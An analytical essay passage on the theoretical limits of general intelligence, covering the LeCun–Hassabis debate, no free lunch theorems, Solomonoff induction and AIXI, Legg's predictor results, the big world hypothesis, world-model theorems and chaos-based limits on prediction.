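In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun used a counting argument to claim that human intelligence is not general. Each human eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. If each fibre is either active or inactive, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions that sort the possible signals into two classes, and LeCun said the visual cortex could compute only a tiny fraction of them. Even a brain that stored 10¹⁶ bits could represent at most 2^(10¹⁶) functions. That exponent has 17 digits, whereas the exponent in LeCun's total has 301,030.

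He also imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random order. He argued that the child would never see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive at neurons far from each other. Fridman replied that people can still learn in an impressive number of domains.

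LeCun's two arguments are about different things, because nearly all the functions he counts are patternless and scrambled vision is not. About 2.3 megabytes would be enough to record the new order of the fibres, and a program could work out much of the original order by noting which fibres tend to be active together. If LeCun is right about the child, the example shows that the brain's wiring suits a particular kind of world, but not that a more flexible learner would fail.

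LeCun returned to the subject on 15 December 2025 in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, the podcast episode that started his exchange with Hassabis. This time he used the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they have too little memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

In his reply on X, which The Decoder quotes at length, Hassabis conceded that the no free lunch theorems force any finite system to specialise to some extent in the tasks it learns. He used "generality" to mean that a system's architecture could learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and he described both brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he thought it more remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and jumbo jets.

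Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, respond that they are not confusing general with universal intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that even if brains were, finite time, memory and attention would limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis is right that any of these functions can be learned in principle, since each has a finite table. But a learner can get a patternless table right only by seeing every entry. For a function of 50 inputs, at one entry per second, that would take about 36 million years. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory could also store the table, so Hassabis's standard hardly distinguishes intelligent systems from programmable ones. LeCun's standard is too strict, since people fall short of it by failing at tasks that nobody has any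 reason to do. They disagree mostly about which standard should define "general", which doesn't affect how many useful tasks one machine could learn.

### Adaptability as an alternative goal

Goldfeder and colleagues call their alternative to AGI Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Besides learning to surpass humans at human tasks, a system would have to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They think an ever-growing list of tests would be a poor substitute because it would never be complete. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

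They argue from the no free lunch theorems that definitions of AGI covering every computable task are infeasible. This objection does not quite fit Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives simpler environments more weight instead of counting all of them equally. They also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few should do better. But this assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. A short program for addition can do infinitely many sums, and learning to read helps with almost every school subject.

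The stronger evidence for specialisation is that tasks sometimes interfere with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues cite research on negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same parameters. They also point to AlphaFold, which dramatically improved protein structure prediction because its designers built and trained it for that purpose. They conclude that tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

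However, they allow that a combined system could match the specialists if it developed specialised parts and sent each task to the right one, as some large networks already do. Such a system would still be flexible, since flexibility does not depend on internal organisation. Their argument is therefore mainly about the design of capable systems. They do not estimate how many specialised parts one system could contain.

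### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it is meaningless to call a system generally intelligent without saying which tasks it will face, and how often. Majumdar defines AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computation and memory. The definition has nine requirements, including adaptation and transfer between tasks. The simplest is breadth, which requires that for a task t drawn from the distribution,

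P(performance on t ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the permitted failure rate.

Under this definition a system can be an AGI for one distribution and not for another. Majumdar's proof uses two extreme distributions, each with only one task. The system does one of these tasks well and the other badly. This shows that the distribution matters, but doing well on one task is not what people usually mean by generality. Another theorem shows that if a system has to do well under every possible distribution, its guaranteed score is its score on its worst task. A system that scored 90% on each of 99 tasks and 10% on one other would have a guaranteed score of 10%.

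Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy a system's generality, but the theorem behind this claim is weaker because it requires a change larger than δ. Suppose a system has to pass 95% of tasks and passes 99%. If 1% of its tasks are replaced by one that it always fails, it still passes about 98%. An adversary has to replace more than 5% of the tasks to guarantee failure this way, and a tiny change is enough only if the system was already at the threshold.

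The paper also argues that no AI could reliably certify that it, or a successor it had designed, was an AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about the program's behaviour. But the theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. A tester who can draw tasks from the distribution and score the results could normally estimate an agent's success rate to within about one percentage point by running it on 10,000 tasks. The estimate would not be a proof, but engineers rarely need one to compare two systems.

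The counting arguments do show that anyone who claims a system is general should say which tasks they mean. Majumdar goes further and calls forecasts of AGI category errors, but a forecaster can meet this requirement by naming a distribution of tasks, such as those employers paid people to do in a particular year. The theorems don't rule out a system that does well on that distribution, or on a much broader one.

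### Patternless functions and real tasks

The main reply to all these arguments is that almost every function in the count is useless. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, makes this precise. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ of the tables for functions of 50 inputs has a program even 100 bits shorter than the table itself. The rest are effectively lists of a quadrillion coin tosses, and people would not recognise the ability to reproduce them as a skill.

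Tasks that somebody can describe are much rarer. A page of 3,000 characters takes about 24,000 bits, so at most about 2^24,000 tasks fit on one page. The system with 10¹³ bits has far more settings than that. It could also keep one general program for carrying out instructions and load a new page for each task. So counting cannot rule out a machine that performs every task a person could specify. An obstacle would have to come from the time needed to carry out the instructions or the difficulty of finding them.

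Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use this idea to explain why learning works in practice. They first prove their own version of a no free lunch theorem. Suppose n examples have random labels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model that assigns probabilities to the labels can be used to compress them, and random labels are almost never compressible. With high probability, every model p therefore needs an average of at least about

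1 − K(p) / n bits per label,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the model, and small terms are left out. Pure guessing takes 1 bit per label. With a billion random labels, a model that takes a million bits to describe can save at most about a thousandth of a bit on each.

Conversely, if a small model compresses a large set of labels, the labels were not random. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks compressed the labels of most of the datasets they tested, including standard image collections and a variety of tables. In one experiment, they trained networks designed for images on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks. Each column of a table became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well, even though the assumptions about images built into their design were wrong for this data.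 Their bias toward simple functions accounted for most of their success.

Language models showed the same bias towards simplicity. The researchers generated sequences of whole numbers from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, produced simple sequences of ten binary digits far more often than chance would. Real data and neural networks seem to share this bias, so one kind of network can learn many kinds of task.

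Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how much a system loses by choosing among specialised learners automatically. If it tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and kept the best, there would be a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's error rate on new data was within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. Running that many models would be impractical, but the calculation shows that a lack of data need not prevent one system from choosing the right specialist. They also note that the field has moved from separate methods for language, images and tables towards a single architecture, the transformer. This trend fits poorly with Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that specialists will win, although a shared architecture can still produce specialised systems after training.

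The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, about the computational neuroscientist, gives a related explanation of why real tasks are learnable. On this view, any intelligent behaviour that a system can compute efficiently is a combination of many simple functions, each with only a few variables. Suppose 49 functions, each with two binary inputs, are arranged like the matches in a knockout tournament to combine 50 inputs into one output. Each function has a table with four entries, so 196 bits are enough to specify all 49, whereas an arbitrary function of 50 inputs needs more than 10¹⁵.

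But simplicity alone does not make a task learnable. Decryption programs are also short and built from many small steps, yet they are infeasible to learn if the codes are secure. Experiments on images, tables and short number sequences cannot show that every human ability is easier to learn than decryption. The low-complexity reply therefore answers the counting arguments but leaves open the previous section's question about human behaviour.

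### No ceiling near human breadth

Counting arguments establish unconditionally that no finite system is universal, whatever hardware or training methods are developed in the future. They also show that every successful learner depends on assumptions about its tasks, which is why Guerzhoy could treat the search for a suitable inductive bias as an open engineering question.

The no free lunch theorems imply that a learner that gains on some of all possible functions must lose on others, but those losses can fall entirely on functions with no pattern. The theorems therefore don't show that a machine must give up one useful ability to gain another. For example, a learner could improve at medicine, law and plumbing while getting worse only at predicting coin tosses.

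The count also doesn't imply that machines can be only slightly more flexible than people. A system with 10¹³ bits and one with twice as many are both extremely specialised by this measure, because each can represent only a tiny fraction of the functions of 50 inputs. Yet the larger system can represent up to 2^(10¹³) times as many of these functions as the smaller one. LeCun does not infer a limit on machines from human specialisation. In a talk reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said that machines could reach human-level intelligence.

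## Agents that are simpler than their environment

Counting arguments treat each task as a fixed table of answers. An agent in the world must predict what will happen next and act on its prediction, often in surroundings far more complex than itself. The limits on such an agent are harder to dismiss than the no free lunch theorems, because they hold even if the world follows rules a computer could run.

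### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Consider a program that reads a string of binary digits and predicts the next one. For any such program p, there is a computable sequence that p gets wrong at every step. To build it, run p on the digits so far and write down the opposite of its prediction:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₙ).

Suppose p predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 when they are tied. Each digit of the sequence is chosen to be the opposite of p's prediction. The program first predicts 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so it predicts 0 and the third digit is 1. The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010…. A better program would notice the alternation, but the same construction would then produce another sequence that the better program predicts incorrectly.

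This is called a diagonal argument. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used it in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He noted that randomness does not help the predictor, because the construction can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to choose and write down that one. The predictor then does little better than chance.

For every computable predictor, including the human brain if brains are computable, there is a computable sequence it cannot learn. But the program that generates that sequence has to run a copy of the predictor at every step. The weather does not do this, though a poker opponent or a rival trading firm might try. They would need roughly as much computing power as the predictor they wanted to defeat.

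### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does learn every computable sequence. It escapes the diagonal argument because no computer can run it. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) explains the idea with coin flips. Feed a universal computer a random string of digits as its program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output starts with x:

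ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−length of q),

where the sum runs over the programs q whose output starts with x. A program of 10 digits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 digits a weight of about one in a million, so short explanations count for far more than long ones.

As digits arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output does not match them. It then predicts the digit that most of the remaining weight supports. The total weight is at most 1 at the start. Whenever the predictor makes a mistake, at least half of the surviving weight was on programs that have just failed. If the sequence has a program of k digits, that program's weight of 2^(−k) always survives. After m mistakes, therefore,

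2^(−k) ≤ 2^(−m), so m ≤ k.

A sequence with a 100-digit program causes at most 100 mistakes, however long it continues.

This bound also shows that the predictor is uncomputable. If a computer could run it, the diagonal construction would yield a computable sequence on which it was always wrong. But a program of some finite length would generate that sequence, so the bound would allow only finitely many mistakes, which is a contradiction. The underlying difficulty is the halting problem, since no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is still running will ever print its next digit.

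### The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

Legg and Hutter extended this approach from prediction to action. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, updates the weights after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, explain that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its later reward. They add that a specialised learner may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks.

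The weights make the score an unusual measure of flexibility, because mastering an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits adds at most 2^(−1000), or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The weights also depend on the universal computer used to measure program length. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the computer alters the bound on mistakes only by a constant. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice can matter much more for AIXI. With a badly chosen computer, AIXI initially assigns such a high probability to any departure from a fixed routine ending all reward that it never tries one. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, which supports Majumdar's point that generality is relative to a choice of tasks.

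AIXI is uncomputable because it relies on Solomonoff's method. In another 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter proved that even a program that may revise its answer any finite number of times, and need not indicate when it has finished, cannot compute AIXI. Such a program can, however, find actions whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

Hutter's 2000 paper also describes a computable version, AIXItl, which competes only with programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. It does at least as well as any of them whose claims about its own performance have a sufficiently short proof. This takes about

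t × 2^l steps per decision.

If t is a billion, Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole observable universe would be enough for a single decision only if l were at most 368 bits, or 46 bytes. That much computation is needed for a guarantee against every competing program, and a useful machine does not need that guarantee.

Genewein and colleagues describe more sophisticated approximations, but say that researchers have yet to find practical ones that scale. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text approximates Solomonoff's method with limited resources. This gives some reason to think that current methods could achieve a great deal, though they call the theoretical case neither complete nor conclusive.

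### General predictors have to be complex

Legg asked whether a simple computable program could come close to Solomonoff's predictor. He proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Simple programs can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random digits followed by endless zeros, a program that always predicts 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

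The proof uses the diagonal construction. The sequence that defeats a predictor p is hardly more complex than p, because its program is p plus a fixed instruction to output the opposite of what p predicts. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n. So p must also be more complex than n, give or take a constant.

Legg also showed that predictors of about this size exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that keep printing digits forever. A predictor with h built into it can run all the programs of up to n bits in parallel and wait until h of them have printed enough digits. It then copies the next digit from one that matches the observations. Early on, these h programs may include some that will later stop printing, but eventually only those that print forever remain. Writing down h takes about n bits. No algorithm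 can compute h for every n, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but gives no general way to build it.

This theorem concerns the program's complexity before it receives any data. For a neural network, that includes the learning algorithm and initial settings but not what the network learns in training. A 100-kilobyte learning program therefore cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to, say, a million bits.

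Another result in the same paper makes this limit less restrictive than it sounds. A single short program can learn to predict, from some point on, every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to generate. If natural processes can be computed reasonably quickly, a simple agent can eventually learn their patterns.

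The short program is far too slow to use, however. After 100 digits, it tries about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg points out that the diagonal argument also applies to running time. For any predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong and that takes only slightly longer to generate than the predictions do. This limit is more relevant to real machines, since it applies to sequences that a slightly faster computer could produce.

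### Generality that nobody can prove

Legg's other main result is that any consistent formal system for mathematics that can express claims of the form "program p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" cannot prove any such claim when n is above some value m. Infinitely many of these unprovable claims are true.

To see why, suppose that such proofs existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that established a claim of this form, and print the predictor p in that proof. The program would need only some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes 20 binary digits to write down, so it would be a short description of p. But by the previous theorem, p has a complexity of about a million bits, so there can be no such proof. Legg estimated that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

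Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This is true of modern AI, where engineers find out what their models can do largely by testing them. Legg also wrote that mathematics cannot be used to discover extremely powerful learners, but this claim goes further than the theorem. Nobody can prove that a predictor can learn to predict every sequence up to a high complexity, but a mathematician may still be able to prove that it can do so for a large and useful class, as Legg did for sequences that are quick to compute.

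### The big world hypothesis

Legg gave his predictors unlimited time and memory, but real agents have little of either and are part of the world they are trying to predict. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every possible action. An agent inside the environment cannot, because a complete model would have to include a model of the agent as large as the agent itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy report a similar theorem, that nothing within the universe can model all of it.

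Most tasks do not require a complete model. A street map is useful even though it leaves out the person reading it. How much an agent loses by leaving things out matters more than whether its model is complete.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many decision problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton's group had already set the goal of creating long-lived agents in a "vastly more complex world". According to a summary of Javed's talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data. The hypothesis is about typical problems, and nobody has proved it.

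Its supporters propose continual learning, in which an agent keeps updating itself throughout its life. Suppose a delivery robot can remember the details of 1,000 streets in a country with a million. If its makers train it once and then freeze it, it can know at most 0.1% of the streets. If it keeps learning and works in one town at a time, it can memorise each town and overwrite it when it moves on, so the same memory covers nearly every street it uses. The country seems to change from the robot's perspective, even though it hasn't, because each new town contradicts what the robot last learned. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this apparent change as a general feature of big worlds. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) accordingly proposes judging agents with a fixed capacity by their average error over an unlimited future.

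Continual learning helps the robot only because its next delivery is usually near its last one. If each delivery were to a random street, the robot would do no better than the frozen version. A small agent does not necessarily do badly in a big world. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh cite a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues that bounds how far a simple learning agent can fall behind the best unbounded one. The bound depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity, so it does not guarantee that the gap is small.

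### An agent inside a computation

Researchers who study big worlds usually limit the agent by hand, for example by capping its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent's position inside its environment. Its example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules are enough to run any algorithm, so a large enough patch of cells could act as an agent.

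Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind faces a partially observed decision problem with infinitely many states. The agent occupies a finite part of its environment, so there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. Making the agent larger helps, but it remains smaller than its environment.

They then propose a measure of adaptability called interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

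An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that endlessly repeats one action scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple, and so does one that acts randomly, because its behaviour can't be predicted from its past. The maximum score rises with the agent's capacity.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so in practice they compare the errors of two predictors, one frozen and one that keeps learning. Interactivity is the frozen predictor's total error over the next stretch of behaviour minus the learning predictor's, so totals of 50 and 20 give an interactivity of 30. They prove that an agent that maximises interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second part follows almost directly from the definition, because once an agent stops learning, its two predictors are identical and it scores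 zero. An agent with another aim, such as keeping a small warehouse tidy, might do just as well after it stops learning.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested whether neural networks can keep adapting. The agent observed only its own actions and had to choose actions that it could predict if it kept learning but not if it stopped. Networks made of purely linear layers did this by producing slowly shifting waves. Adding layers improved their scores a lot, while widening the layers helped slightly. Networks with ReLUs, a standard nonlinear component, soon failed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Since nearly all modern AI uses nonlinear networks, the result gives reason to worry about present training methods. But it comes from one artificial task, and the researchers describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative.

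### What a competent agent must know

The big world hypothesis matters more if agents must model the world to be flexible. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that agents must do so to be competent at a wide range of long-term goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that agents could be flexible without modelling the world, because the world is its own best model.

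*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it to mean estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its laws never change, that the agent can see the current state, and that every state is reachable from every other. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

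The proof shows how to extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can restart a jammed machine, and we want to find out how often this works. We give the robot a goal that it can meet either by pressing the left button and then having at most k successes in 100 restarts, or by pressing the right button and then having more than k. If k is 10, a competent robot will press the right button, and if k is 95 it will press the left. If it switches at around 70, we can infer that restarting works about 70% of the time.

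The error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and at most about 0.0105 if it can handle goals with 5,001 steps. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound for 51 steps is 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so the agent could be badly wrong about rare events and still meet the standard.

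Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices an optimal agent of this kind makes give no information about the size of any transition probability. The agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it does not have to estimate how likely that is.

A test of the extraction method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result therefore seems to hold even when an agent's abilities are somewhat uneven, at least in a very small world.

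*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions by extending it to agents that act randomly and to environments that agents can only partly observe. For agents that act randomly, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2 and gives a somewhat less accurate model. The paper also shows that the agent needs to succeed at a smaller set of goals than the original theorem required.

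Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which is difficult because the world is complex, open and only partly observable. Where such a model can't be learned, nothing guarantees that an agent will succeed at long-term tasks. Together with the big world hypothesis, this is a serious argument against the possibility of a fixed system that is reliable everywhere, because the system would be too small to store an accurate model of everything it might encounter. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will have to do some of their learning while they carry out tasks, at a pace set by how quickly they can interact with their surroundings.

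How much this restricts flexibility depends on how detailed the model has to be. The theorem covers the states that appear in the agent's goals. A household robot needs to predict what happens when it pushes a cup off a table, but not how each molecule of the cup moves. As Richens and colleagues say, the theorem also applies to people. It gives no estimate of how large a model people or machines would need.

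### How much room remains above human level

Genewein and colleagues discuss these limits while trying to work out how far AI could advance beyond human level. They list six kinds of limit that even a superintelligent system would face.

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or societies take time unless a simulation can replace them |
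| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Observations are incomplete and measurements imprecise |
| Complexity theory | Some problems are intractable, though often only in the worst case |
| Logic | Some true statements have no proof, and some problems have no algorithm |

They place AIXI at the top of a scale, human-level AGI much lower, and artificial superintelligence between the two. A superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, especially if many systems work together. Unlike people, programs can run faster on better hardware, make exact copies of themselves along with everything they have learned, and share their experience directly. More computing power increases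 their advantage over people.

The theorems are consistent with this view because human size has no special status in them. Legg's bound rises with the complexity of the predictor, and the maximum interactivity of an agent rises with its capacity. Like the counting arguments, the theorems leave room for a machine that is tiny compared with the world but far surpasses a person.

The distance to AIXI does not show that engineers can cover much of it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in intelligence. They also say it is hard to predict from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing. The limits set by real time and physical manipulation may matter most in practice, because faster thinking does not make a clinical trial much shorter.

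### The Infinite Choice Barrier

In 2025 a writer named Schlereth posted a series of papers online claiming to prove that AGI is mathematically impossible. The announcement by mmschlereth (2025), *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, lists three theorems, on "semantic closure", the impossibility of computing new conceptual frames, and the failure of statistics in open-ended settings. A LessWrong post, also called *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, defines AGI as an algorithm that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level, but its central theorem compares the algorithm's answers with the optimal answer to each problem.

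These are different standards, and people do not meet the second one either. Readers of ICBTheory's *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* raised this objection in the comments, and several cited the human brain as a counterexample.

*AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, the second paper in the series, uses information theory to argue that more information increases uncertainty in some problems with heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme possibilities carry a lot of weight. A basic theorem of Claude Shannon's information theory is that an observation cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about a fixed quantity if that uncertainty was initially finite. A single observation can still increase it, as when a surprising test result leaves a doctor less sure of a diagnosis. For uncertainty to keep growing, new possibilities would have to keep appearing as the agent learned, and the paper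 would need to show that real tasks are like this.

The third paper claims that many real problems, especially those involving social meaning, are incompressible and therefore unlearnable by any finite algorithm. Children's ability to learn social rules counts against this claim, which would also be very hard to prove. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe Gregory Chaitin's theorem that no formal system can prove that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above a certain level, even though nearly all long strings do. The same limit would apply to a proof that a detailed record of human behaviour was incompressible.

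## Chaos, complex systems and the limits of prediction

An agent in a big world has to leave things out of its model. Even with a complete model, chaos would prevent long-range prediction, because nobody can measure the present exactly. Some writers infer a limit on what any intelligence could achieve. Landgrebe and Smith go further and base their case against AGI on the limits of modelling.

### The prediction horizon

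In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster has the right equations and unlimited computing power, but measures the starting state with a small error δ. After a time t, the error in the forecast is about

δ × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when its error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. This happens at the time T for which δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

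T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better measurements do little to extend the horizon because it grows only with the logarithm of their accuracy. Instruments a thousand times as accurate add ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. An error doubles in ln(2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ, so the gain is only about ten doubling times. If errors double every day, a forecast that used to last 5 days will last 15. Another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 25.

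In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant and argues that no agent can compute its own horizon for every chaotic environment. The proof is a sketch, and it requires the agent to establish that its predictions stay accurate from every possible starting state. In practice, forecasters estimate their horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

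### Weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is even less predictable than the formula suggests, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Suppose an error takes a day to spread from eddies 100 kilometres across to systems twice that size, half a day to spread from 50 kilometres to 100, a quarter of a day from 25 to 50, and so on. However small the eddy in which the error starts, it reaches the large systems within

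1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 days.

Under these conditions, even perfect measurements of all but the smallest eddies would not extend the forecast beyond two days. Lorenz's work led to an accepted limit of about two weeks for forecasts of the real atmosphere.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that figure. The researchers used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that learned to forecast from past weather records. They adjusted the starting conditions so that GraphCast's output matched the later weather, and its forecasts were then accurate for at least 33 days. These were hindcasts, or forecasts of weather that had already happened, so nobody could have made the same adjustments in advance. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second network, Pangu-Weather, its forecasts also improved, but by less. Some of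 the adjustments therefore corrected measurement errors, while others probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

The experiment shows that a model can follow the weather for a month from some starting conditions, but not that anyone could measure those conditions. A learned model may also smooth away the small disturbances whose growth sets Lorenz's limit, which would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but the forecast range still grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the initial measurements.

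### Ceilings on superintelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this reasoning to a machine with unlimited intelligence that still has to obey the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A machine might have little room to surpass people at a task either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because nobody can do it well. They argue that chaos puts some tasks in the second group. They note that detailed weather simulations do worse than historical averages when forecasting more than about ten days ahead. Forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate, and Heninger and Johnson suspect this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

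Heninger (2023) works out a simpler case, an idealised pinball table on which a ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them have a length L of 5 centimetres. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the expected point, the surface there faces a slightly different direction, and the ball leaves at the wrong angle. A sideways error of d before the bounce changes the ball's direction by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error is at least

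(2L/R) × d = 5d.

Errors therefore grow at least fivefold with every bounce, so λ is ln 5 per bounce. The table shows how many bounces it takes for the error to reach 2 centimetres, at which point the ball may miss the next disk.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Diameter of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 11.9 |

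Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because quantum mechanics rules out locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The uncertainty principle is much less restrictive for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, it allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would raise the limit to about 22 bounces, though heat and vibration would probably spoil the prediction sooner. The mistake barely affects the argument, since ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

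Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than people do. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change chaotically, which makes even averages hard to forecast.

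AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) also applies the argument to brains, estimating that when neurons behave chaotically, errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. A perfect copy of somebody's brain would soon stop matching the original. Chaos would make it harder for a machine to manipulate people by simulating their reactions. It would also make it harder to build AGI by simulating a brain, since the simulation might have to represent proteins or even atoms to capture the disturbances that matter.

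However, diverging from the original would not make a copy less intelligent. It might choose different words in the same conversation and still make sense. AI Impacts itself raises the possibility of sampling human-like behaviour without predicting what a given person will do. It also suggests that brains may need chaos for some of their abilities, which ordinary computers might be unable to reproduce if the chaos amplifies quantum effects. But if chaos gives the brain only unpredictability, a computer can get that from a random number generator.

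### Computational irreducibility

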